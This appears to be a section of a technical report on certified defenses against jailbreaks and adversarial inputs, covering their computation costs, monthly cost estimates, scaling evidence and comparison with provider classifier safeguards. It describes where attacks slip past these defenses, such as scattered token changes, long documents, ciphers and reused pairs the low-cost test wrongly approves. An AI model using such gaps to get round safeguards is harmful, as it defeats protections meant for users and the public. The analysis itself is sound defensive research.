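The cost of smoothing depends mainly on how many noisy copies of the input the model has to classify. Answering a request takes far fewer copies than certifying the answer, which means proving how large an alteration it would survive. Cohen and colleagues' system can answer by taking a vote over 100 copies, and it abstains if the result is too close. To certify, it uses 100 copies to guess the winning class and then 100,000 new ones to estimate how often that class wins. On a single graphics card, answering took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and certifying took 110 seconds.

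The vote protects against altered inputs whether or not anyone computes a certificate, which only measures that protection. A deployer can therefore serve users with a small vote and run the expensive proof only on a sample of past requests, to estimate what share of its traffic is protected. The deployer then doesn't know whether any particular live answer has a certificate. Small votes also abstain more often. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, increasing the vote from 100 copies to 1,000 cut abstentions from 12% to 4%.

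Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe a stricter use, in which the system certifies every incoming input and abstains if the proof fails. *CertMoE* (2026), which certifies language models built from many specialized sub-networks, treats certification as a one-time computation for each input that needs it, with no effect on standard use. A buyer who hears this from a seller should ask whether standard use includes the smoothed model's vote, because a certificate for the smoothed model doesn't cover an answer from a single run of the base model.

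### How the number of copies caps the radius

Even if all copies agree, the defender can't conclude that the winning class would get 100% of all possible copies. Let n be the number of copies and α (alpha) the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong, which is 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. The winning share is then at least α^(1/n), so the largest radius the system can certify with Gaussian noise is

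R = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the smoothing formula.

| Copies, all in agreement | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Ten copies certify essentially nothing. A hundred can certify more than a third of the radius that a million can, and each further tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

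Extra copies increase the certified radius even less when the vote is not unanimous. If the winning class gets 99% of the copies, the true radius is 2.33σ. The system can certify about 1.98σ with 1,000 copies and 2.29σ with 100,000, so the additional 0.3σ requires a hundred times as many copies.

### Why a text detector needs so many copies

Chen and colleagues ran a million copies of each prompt, or 50 million in total, to certify each configuration of their detectors. All the experiments together took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Most of that work was unnecessary for the headline result. The average radius for masking was still 1.64 tokens when they recalculated it for 100,000 copies per prompt, and it fell to 1.39 for 10,000.

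The detector's very low threshold also requires many copies of each harmless prompt. If none of 100,000 copies raised an alarm, Chen and colleagues could be 99% sure that the prompt's true score was below 0.000046. Being 95% sure of the same bound takes about 65,000 copies.

With a low threshold, the detector takes a lot of computation to run as well as to certify. Suppose it masks 10% of the tokens in each copy of a request, flags every copy of a harmful request before an attack alters it, and refuses if it flags even one copy. The masking formula gives the lowest score an attack can produce, which determines how many copies the live system needs for a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

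| Altered tokens covered | Lowest possible score | Copies needed per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Each additional altered token that the defense covers multiplies the cost of every request by ten. The cheap method that works for images, a vote over 100 copies, would cover only one altered token in text.

### Counting calls and measuring delay

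Erase-and-check has no sampling error, so its computation can be measured by counting checks. Covering a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, while covering up to two added tokens anywhere in a 20-token prompt takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. The second total grows with the length of the prompt as received. Kumar and colleagues also extend the method to several separate blocks of added text. Covering two blocks of up to 20 tokens each in a 100-token prompt takes more than a million checks.

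The system can stop as soon as one check flags the prompt, but a harmless prompt has to go through all of them. Honest users therefore account for most of the extra computation and wait the longest.

For smoothing over written answers, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports measured times of 0.7 seconds for an undefended model, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. The time rises almost in proportion to the number of copies, which suggests that the copies ran one after another.

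Honest users may wait longer than these figures suggest. The times appear alongside results for attack prompts, which mostly end in refusals, and refusals are much shorter than normal answers. An accepted prompt also needs one more run to answer the original prompt. If a language model repairs each copy, ten copies take ten repairs, ten trial answers and one final answer, or 21 runs in total.

Ordinary safeguards are much faster. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, measured the delay that 13 guardrail setups added to harmless prompts. Most added about half a second or less, and several detectors that read only the prompt added almost nothing. A detector always added more delay when it checked the answer instead of the prompt, because it had to wait for the model to finish writing. SmoothLLM needed no extra graphics memory because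 it reuses the model it protects, so memory is a minor burden of smoothing compared with the repeated runs.

### Ways to reduce the computation

The simplest way to cut the cost is to have the model write less. Chen and colleagues told their detector to answer with a single word, so nearly all of its cost came from reading the input. A system that smooths full answers could stop the answer to each copy after about 20 tokens, check for a refusal, and finish only the answer it will return. This check would miss cases where the model begins with a refusal and then helps anyway.

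A model that reads from left to right can cache its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them for any other prompt that starts the same way. This suits erase-and-check against suffixes because every shortened version is the beginning of the full prompt, so the 21 checks together require little more reading than one. The DistilBERT detector reads in both directions, so removing the last word changes its calculations for all the others and they can't be reused. Caching also helps little with smoothing, because the copies usually start to differ within the first few words of the user's text.

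Small detectors reduce the computation each run needs, and preparing the altered copies can be faster too. *CluCERT* (2025) reports generating 1,000 altered copies about 6.8 times faster than an earlier method by substituting synonyms instead of having a language model rewrite the text.

Running model calls in parallel saves time but not money. *SMSR* (2026), a certified defense for agents whose stored memories an attacker may have altered, makes ten calls per query instead of one. When run in parallel, the ten calls take about twice as long as a single call.

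Adaptive sampling reduces the number of copies by stopping when the answer is clear. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) fixes the required radius in advance and draws copies in stages. After each stage, the system issues the certificate, gives up if success looks unlikely, or draws a much larger batch. For a radius of 1σ at 99.9% confidence, 40 unanimous copies are enough, compared with 301 for 2σ and 5,114 for 3σ. Using several stages raises these numbers somewhat because the stages share the permitted chance of error.

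A system that keeps checking until the result is favorable would break the guarantee, because each check is another chance to be wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) solves this with confidence sequences, which give a range after each copy and limit the chance that any of the ranges is wrong. The system can then stop at any point, or continue past its original limit, without exceeding the permitted error. *RRISE* (2026) lists other ways to save computation, such as reusing results from a closely related model, but notes that these methods still require noisy runs for each input.

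Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the proof to one run by weakening the guarantee. In their ImageNet test, ordinary smoothing used 50 runs per image to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it, and certified 70.1% of images at a radius of 0.14. Their substitute, a one-run test calibrated on sample inputs, approved 56.1% with 51 runs per image. Falling back on the full proof whenever the one-run test failed raised this to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs. The comparison favors the substitute because smoothing used the same number of runs for every image. At that noise level, 14 runs that all gave the same class would prove a radius of 0.14 with 99.9% confidence.

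Under the weaker guarantee, the system approves a changed decision on at most 5% of future inputs, on average. It doesn't cover any individual input, so it isn't a certificate in the sense used here. It also assumes that the original inputs resemble the calibration sample, which may be true when an attacker alters other people's photographs. But a jailbreaker chooses both the request and the alteration, and can keep using a pair that the low-compute test wrongly approves.

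Lipschitz networks and other models built for verification avoid smoothing's repeated runs without weakening the guarantee, but they are less accurate. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 35.0% for a one-run network, against 56.1% for smoothing at the same radius, although the two used different architectures. Models built for verification also aren't yet an option for chatbots, which run on transformers.

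### A monthly bill

Consider a service that handles a million requests a month. Each request has 300 tokens of fixed instructions and 200 from the user, and the answer is 300 tokens long. Assume a price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which Anthropic charged for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, at its launch in 2025. One answer then costs

500 × $0.000001 + 300 × $0.000005 = $0.002

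The detector estimate assumes a small open model that costs $0.10 per million tokens and reads 300 tokens per check, including its own instructions. One check costs $0.00003, or $30 a month if it runs once per request. The table gives the total bill, including the answers. The masking rows use the copy counts calculated above and leave out the cost of any model that repairs the copies.

| System | Runs per request | Monthly bill |
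|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1 | $2,000 |
| Vote over ten full answers | 10 | $20,000 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, ten copies | 21 | $35,000 |
| Erase-and-check, suffix of up to 20 tokens | 1 + 21 small | $2,630 |
| Masked detector, one altered token | 1 + 29 small | $2,870 |
| Masked detector, two altered tokens | 1 + 299 small | $10,970 |
| Masked detector, three altered tokens | 1 + 2,995 small | $91,850 |
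| Masked detector, threshold of 0.000046 | 1 + 65,000 small | $1,952,000 |

The Disrupt-and-Rectify row is based on an assumed 300 input tokens and 200 output tokens per repair. Prices change often, but they affect the ratios between the rows much less than the costs themselves. A deployer can substitute its own prices and token counts.

Protecting a small detector against suffixes adds about a third to the bill before any caching, while voting over full answers multiplies the bill by ten. But a small detector is expensive if it needs thousands of copies. Erase-and-check also becomes expensive when the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt. Covering two added tokens anywhere in the user's 200 takes 20,101 checks, which would cost about $603,000 a month.

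Stopping each trial answer after 20 tokens would cut the $20,000 bill to about $7,400, if the system can then finish the answer it selects. Caching the fixed instructions would save less, at most $3,000, because output accounts for three-quarters of the cost.

Certification would be a separate expense. Certifying every answer's label with 100,000 copies would cost $200 per request, or $200 million a month. Certifying 500 past requests with 1,000 copies each would cost $1,000, which is affordable as an occasional audit.

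Published cost estimates need checking against real usage. *SMSR* estimates that its ten calls to Claude Haiku cost about $0.001. But its main experiments cost about $2 for roughly 3,160 calls, or $0.006 per ten calls, six times the estimate.

### Reasoning models and agents

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers generally bill it as output. If the model in the example wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per request, the undefended bill would rise from $2,000 to $27,000 and the bill for a ten-answer vote from $20,000 to $270,000. Stopping the copies early would no longer save much, since a refusal may not come until the reasoning ends. Erase-and-check would still cost $630, about 2% of the new undefended bill, because its detector reads only the prompt.

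Long inputs raise the cost. If a user pastes in a 10,000-token document, guarding against one added block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in it takes about 200,000 checks of nearly 10,000 tokens each. Without caching, those checks cost about $200 for a single request, even with the small detector.

The extra calls and delay add up over an agent's steps. An agent that takes 50 steps would make 500 calls if the defense ran ten copies at each step. At the speeds measured for Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, the task would take more than six minutes instead of 35 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would reduce the delay, but each step would still have to wait for the slowest copy.

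The permitted errors also add up across steps. With 99.9% confidence at each step, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a 50-step task could be as high as 5%. Keeping that chance to 0.1% for the whole task requires 99.998% confidence at each step, which takes about 57% more copies for the same radius when the votes are unanimous.

Voting once on the outcome of the whole task would avoid this accumulation, but the agent would have to complete the task ten times. That is possible for research or calculations. An agent that sends emails or makes payments would need a simulated environment for the trial runs, and the vote would protect only the decisions the agent made in the simulation.

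## Estimating how the costs change with model scale

Researchers have tested most provable defenses on models much smaller than the ones companies sell, so a buyer has to estimate how a defense would work on a larger model. Model size could affect how much performance the defense takes away, the radius it can certify, the cost of training, and the price of each extra run. Some of these may improve while others worsen. For example, a larger model may handle damaged text better but make each copy of that text more expensive to process.

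### Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters

The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from *LipNeXt* (January 2026), which scaled up Lipschitz networks for image recognition. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and the gains from enlarging them soon leveled off.

One obstacle was the cost of training. Designers keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. After an ordinary training step the matrices are no longer orthogonal, and making them orthogonal again takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead moves each matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, using an approximation that adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The approximation is accurate for small steps, which larger models use anyway. The network combines neighboring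 parts of a picture by shifting some of the features one position in each direction, without attention layers or convolutions.

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent, on ImageNet. The researchers trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
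| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 points at a radius of 1. The paper's headline gain of 8 points at a radius of 1 doesn't isolate the effect of size, because it compares the paper's largest network with one that has a different design and a fortieth of the parameters. At the smaller radius, the largest network's certified accuracy was only 0.5 points higher than that of a BRONet trained on extra images.

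A controlled test on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is more informative about the effect of model size. It made the layers wider while keeping the design and the number of layers fixed.

| Approximate parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
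| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling added about 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers helped less. Going from 64 to 128 layers raised clean accuracy by half a point and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

These gains are steady but small compared with the gap between LipNeXt and the diffusion-based smoothing system from 2022, which reached a clean accuracy of 77.1% and certified 54.3% of ImageNet pictures at the same radius. If every doubling kept adding 1.8 points, LipNeXt would need about 18 more doublings to certify as many, which would give it some 500 trillion parameters. The smoothing system did have one advantage, because its classifier had trained on extra data. LipNeXt also produces its certificate in a single run, but a buyer who can afford smoothing's repeated runs would currently get a far more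 accurate system.

Training for a larger radius may reduce clean accuracy less in larger networks. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14 lowered clean accuracy by 27 points for LiResNet and by 16 for the largest LipNeXt, though their different designs probably account for part of the gap.

Training time grew in proportion to model size. On a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, each pass through the data took 8.9 minutes with 1 billion parameters and 17.8 minutes with 2 billion. LipNeXt kept these times low by using low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that low precision makes the certificate depend on rounding errors throughout the system. They cite a flaw in another certifier, which reported 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as certified at a radius of 1.58 even though researchers found successful attacks within that radius. A buyer of a large Lipschitz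 network should therefore ask how the developer bounded the numerical error.

### Why larger networks need more data

On small datasets, a larger network can certify fewer inputs. When researchers enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. The researchers attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns to resist alterations of its training pictures but not of new ones. Adding pictures from a diffusion model to the training set raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%, and a network with 512 million parameters reached 55.8%.

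Brau and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) for the finding that doubling the training data adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that rate, a gain of 15 points takes eight times as much data. Prach and Lampert also proved that robust learning can require vastly more data than ordinary learning.

The proof can be illustrated with examples that each contain 26 large on/off switches and one very faint signal. An ordinary classifier can always read the correct label from the signal. An attacker can erase the signal with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn how the label depends on the switches. If that rule is arbitrary, the classifier has to be trained on all 67 million combinations to label them all reliably. A million examples cover at most 1.5% of the combinations, and the classifier has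 to guess the rest, which keeps its robust accuracy below 51%. A perfect robust classifier exists, but it can't be learned from that much data. Each additional switch doubles the number of examples needed.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in real pictures. CIFAR-10 pictures contain faint patterns that are enough for accurate classification but too weak for a robust classifier to use. Lipschitz networks could fit their training pictures robustly, so a lack of capacity did not limit their performance on new ones. A provider that enlarges such a network without collecting or generating more data may therefore see little improvement.

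### The projected limit for uncertified robustness

No system can certify more inputs at a given radius than it classifies robustly, so research on uncertified robustness gives some idea of the upper limit on certified accuracy. Much of this research uses adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to classify the altered inputs correctly. In the usual CIFAR-10 recipe, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

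Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how this kind of robustness grows. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments, and B and E also depend on the quality of the pictures.

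The study's best network classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly after more than 10^21 training operations. The formula predicts a plateau near 90%, and reaching it would take an estimated 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Those 16 extra points would require roughly a billion times the computation, with each doubling adding about half a point. This estimate assumes current methods, and better algorithms could lower it considerably. The same study matched the previous best result with 20% less training computation just by choosing better sizes for the network and dataset.

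The plateau is below 100% partly because the attacks can change what a picture shows. In a small test with people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked pictures. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) finds a related ceiling on certified accuracy. This ceiling falls as the radius grows, and it falls faster for CIFAR-10 than for a set of clothing pictures.

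The two CIFAR-10 projections can't be combined into one forecast because they assume attacks of different sizes. The attacks behind the 10^30 figure may change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps, a straight-line distance of up to 1.74, while Prach and Lampert used a radius of 0.14. Both projections point to diminishing returns, as does *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), which found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

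### What happens as inputs grow

Larger systems often take larger inputs, which creates a separate problem for smoothing. The radius formula for Gaussian noise does not include the number of pixels, so the same vote gives the same radius on a small picture and a large one. But the total noise that the model has to tolerate grows with the picture. For a picture with d pixel values and a noise level of σ, the noise has a length of about σ√d. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the noise is about 388σ long. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that with 100,000 copies, the certificate covers at most about 4σ. The noise therefore moves the picture about a hundred times as far as the largest alteration the certificate can cover.

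The radius shrinks as inputs grow only if the defender has to keep the total amount of noise constant. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the radius diminishes with input size, citing a bound that contains the factor 5/√d. But the bound multiplies this factor by the length of the noise, which grows with √d when σ stays fixed, so for Gaussian noise the limit stays near 5σ.

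Larger images are a bigger problem when an attack changes every pixel slightly. On an ImageNet picture, a straight-line radius of 1 covers a change of only 1/388 to every pixel value, or about two-thirds of one brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the same radius covers 4.6 steps. Covering 8 steps on ImageNet takes a radius of about 12, far beyond any result so far. Other kinds of noise don't solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved for a wide class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable change per pixel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values in the image.

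Adapting the noise to each input is also difficult, according to *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021). If the noise level depends on the input, an attacker who alters the input also changes the noise. In high dimensions, even a small change in the noise level is easy to detect. The length of the noise vector added to an ImageNet picture varies by only about 0.7σ from one noisy copy to the next, while raising the noise level by 1% adds 3.9σ. The certificate has to hold even for a model that reacts to this difference, so the noise level can vary only slightly between neighboring inputs.

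*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reviews several such results, which together suggest that smoothing can't work for high-dimensional inputs. But these results assume that the defender knows little about the model beyond its votes, and according to the paper, further information gives larger radii. Practical results have also been better than the theory suggests. Neighboring pixels in a photograph largely repeat each other, so a good denoiser can remove much of the noise. This is how the diffusion-based system from 2022 could certify more than half of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1. The limits are a reason to doubt very large radii on large inputs, but not to rule out smoothing for images.

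### Language models of different kinds

For written answers, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026) comes closest to a comparison across scale, with a test of four models. The table gives the share of instructions each model followed without a defense and how much each defense reduced that share.

| Model | Instructions followed, no defense | Lost with SmoothLLM | Lost with erase-and-check | Lost with Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned choice |
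|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.1% | 48% | 49% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.6% | 54% | 53% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 49% | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 30% | 25% | 3% |

Stronger models did not consistently lose a smaller share of their performance with SmoothLLM. Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5 performed almost equally well without a defense, but SmoothLLM reduced Qwen2.5's performance by half and GPT-3.5's by less than a third. Qwen2.5 also lost about the same share as Vicuna, although it performed far better than Vicuna without a defense.

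The table is even weaker evidence about the effect of model size. A scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a model and keep everything else as similar as possible. Three of these models have about 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5. The models also differ in training data, fine-tuning, and how they split text into tokens, and any of these differences could explain a trend across the four. With 541 prompts, each SmoothLLM percentage also has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points. GPT-3.5's advantage is probably real, but the differences between the other three could be due to chance.

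Erase-and-check never gives the answering model a damaged prompt, yet its losses follow almost the same pattern as SmoothLLM's. GPT-3.5's smaller loss may therefore have little to do with how well it reads misspelled text.

A plausible way to think about the effect of size is to split the loss into two parts. One comes from prompts that the model misreads even though they still contain the necessary information. A better model should reduce this part, since it will more often work out that "lowrecase" means "lowercase". The other comes from information that the noise has destroyed. If a random change turns "add 17" into "add 12", no model, however large, can tell what the user wrote.

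Image smoothing roughly fits this pattern, with better models helping less where the noise destroyed more of the image. For systems certified at a radius of 1, the share of undefended accuracy lost fell from 25% in 2019 to 13% in 2022, as both the classifier and the method of removing noise improved. At a radius of 2, which takes heavier noise, it fell only from 42% to 32%.

### Better detectors and longer prompts

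Chen and colleagues certified harmful-request detectors built on four models, using the same noise level and threshold for each. The average radius is measured in tokens when the defense replaces random tokens, and in characters when it changes random characters.

| Detector's model | Radius in tokens | Radius in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 3.24 |
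| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 3.84 |
| Estimated limit for a correct detector | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The radius roughly doubled between the weakest and the strongest detector, but most of the improvement did not come from model size. Llama-2-7B is as small as Vicuna and reached 1.86 tokens, while the newer and slightly larger Llama-3-8B did worse. GPT-4o's radius is only 0.1 tokens below the estimated limit, so a better model could gain almost nothing on these short requests.

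Even without that limit, improving the detector would increase the radius only slowly. With masking at a noise level of 10%, the formula certifies two altered tokens only if the detector misses fewer than about 1% of the noisy copies, and three only if it misses fewer than about 0.1%. Each additional token therefore requires a detector that misses about a tenth as many copies.

Longer prompts raise the limit but run into a second one. Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful request up to five times and certified a detector built on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the average radius in tokens when 25% of the tokens are randomly replaced. The third column gives the largest average radius any detector could achieve at this noise level, given how often the noise hides the harmful words.

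| Copies of the request in the prompt | Certified radius | Limit set by the noise | Limit set by the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 4.54 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 6.16 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 6.62 | 7.96 | 14.60 |

With five copies, an attacker would have to alter about 15 tokens to remove the harmful meaning, but the noise caps the certificate at about 8. A perfect detector would add only 1.3 tokens to the current result. The masking version is even closer to its cap. At the threshold Chen and colleagues used, the certificate can cover at most four altered tokens when 10% of the tokens are masked, and the measured average was 3.88. With 25% masked, the maximum is seven and the average was 6.84.

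More noise can raise the cap when a prompt contains enough harmful words. In a different test, which added padding after each request, raising the masking rate from 25% to 50% increased the average radius from 6.57 to 12.35 tokens. The trend becomes meaningless at the extreme. If the system masks everything after the first ten tokens, the radius is infinite because nothing an attacker writes there can have any effect, but the detector also ignores whatever an honest user writes there.

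Repeating a request is a convenient way to study length, but it makes the attacker's task unusually hard because every copy has to change. Many real long prompts don't repeat the request. If a 10,000-token document contains one harmful instruction that depends on three tokens, changing those three makes it harmless, so a correct detector can certify against at most two changed tokens. A buyer therefore can't assume that certificates grow with the length of a user's documents.

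### The price of each extra run

Smoothing needs the same number of copies regardless of model size, so if a larger model costs five times as much to run, the extra expense of smoothing is also five times larger.

Lower prices for model runs would add little protection. In the masked-detector example from the monthly bill, covering one more altered token took ten times as many copies, so a tenfold fall in the price of a run would let the same budget cover only one more token. The undefended service would also become cheaper, so the defense would be just as expensive relative to it.

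A separate detector is the main exception, because it doesn't have to grow with the model it protects. In the same example, guarding against added suffixes cost $630 a month, or 32% of the $2,000 bill for the answers. If the company switched to an answering model that cost ten times as much and kept the same detector, that share would fall to about 3%. But a larger model may be able to follow harmful requests that a small detector misses, such as those written in a cipher or an uncommon language.

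Lipschitz networks of any size avoid repeated runs. For language models, the training cost is unknown because nobody has yet built a transformer with comparable certificates.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing evidence for language models is a test in which only the size changes. It could follow the design that Bartoldson and colleagues used for images. The researchers would take one family of models with the same training data and fine-tuning, in sizes from about 1 to 100 billion parameters, and apply the same defense to each at several fixed noise levels. The tasks should include instructions, calculations, code and long documents, because noise damages them in different ways. For each noise level, the researchers would then fit

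share of performance lost = E + A/N^α

where N is the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain in a model of unlimited size, and A and α describe how quickly the rest disappears.

The test has to be precise, because forecasts that differ widely for much larger models can be close at current sizes. Suppose the loss is 50% with 1 billion parameters and 35% with 10 billion. If E is 20%, the formula gives 27.5% at 100 billion. If E is zero, it gives 24.5%. That 3-point difference would be easy to miss, but at 10 trillion parameters the forecasts would be 22% and 12%. Reducing the margin of error from 7 points to 1.5 takes roughly 12,000 prompts, about 22 times as many as the current benchmark has. Testing five model sizes at five noise levels, including zero noise, would then require 300,000 answers. They would cost about $600 at the price assumed for the monthly bill, or $6,000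 if the models cost ten times as much on average.

The researchers should fit the formula without the largest model, then check whether it predicts that model's result. They should also ask people to reconstruct a sample of the prompts from the noisy text alone. If people can't recover a number or an instruction, a larger model probably can't either, so this test gives an independent estimate of E. For detectors, they should compare the same models at an equal rate of false refusals on ordinary traffic, because a detector can otherwise get a larger radius by flagging more prompts.

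A second round would train each model on noisy text before testing it. This would cost far more, but the intrusion-detection results suggest that such training can matter more than the choice of model. If E were close to zero at the noise level a buyer needs, larger models would eventually remove most of the loss from smoothed answers. If E stayed near 20%, the buyer would do better to limit the guarantee to a detector, even as newer models became available.

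## Comparing the guarantee with safeguards already in use

Providers already protect their models with other safeguards, so a buyer needs to know what a guarantee would add. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the best-documented safeguards and has published figures on their robustness, refusals and computation since 2025.

### What providers run now

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, models trained to spot harmful material in a few high-risk areas. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a written list of rules called the constitution.

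The current design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the prompt and the answer together, and the system combines the two results. These checks run while the model writes, so users can still see the answer as it is written. According to the same paper, OpenAI has a similar two-stage filter. Its first stage only checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a classifier that needs more computation then examines the ones that do.

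Classifiers work alongside other layers. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse, controls who has access, and monitors conversations after they happen. Under its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic used more powerful classifiers for this later review and exempted some users from the live ones. Since June 2026 it has released its strongest models in two forms with the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and goes only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations apply through either a life sciences or a cybersecurity verification program for the latest pair. No certificate can replace this vetting, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may send the same question.

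None of these descriptions mentions a certified defense. A provider may use one without disclosing it, but a buyer can't assume that. Anthropic relies on testing by automated attackers and human red teams, and says in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale covers four things that a certified radius does not measure: how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it.

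### The measured costs of classifiers

The first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They added 23.7% to the cost of computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested. The current design adds roughly 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of traffic.

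*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight questions about weapons, the attack gets an answer with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
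| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The fall in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests, because that figure compares the new rate of 0.05% of individual queries with the 2025 rate of 0.38% of conversations. Compared with the first row of the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

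The gain in robustness is also uncertain. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

These refusal rates apply to classifiers that look for material on weapons. The safeguards on Anthropic's newest models cover more topics and interrupt far more people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions interrupted at under 5% on average when Fable 5 launched in June. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards initially blocked almost all biology queries. An update in August cut these interruptions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the safeguards.

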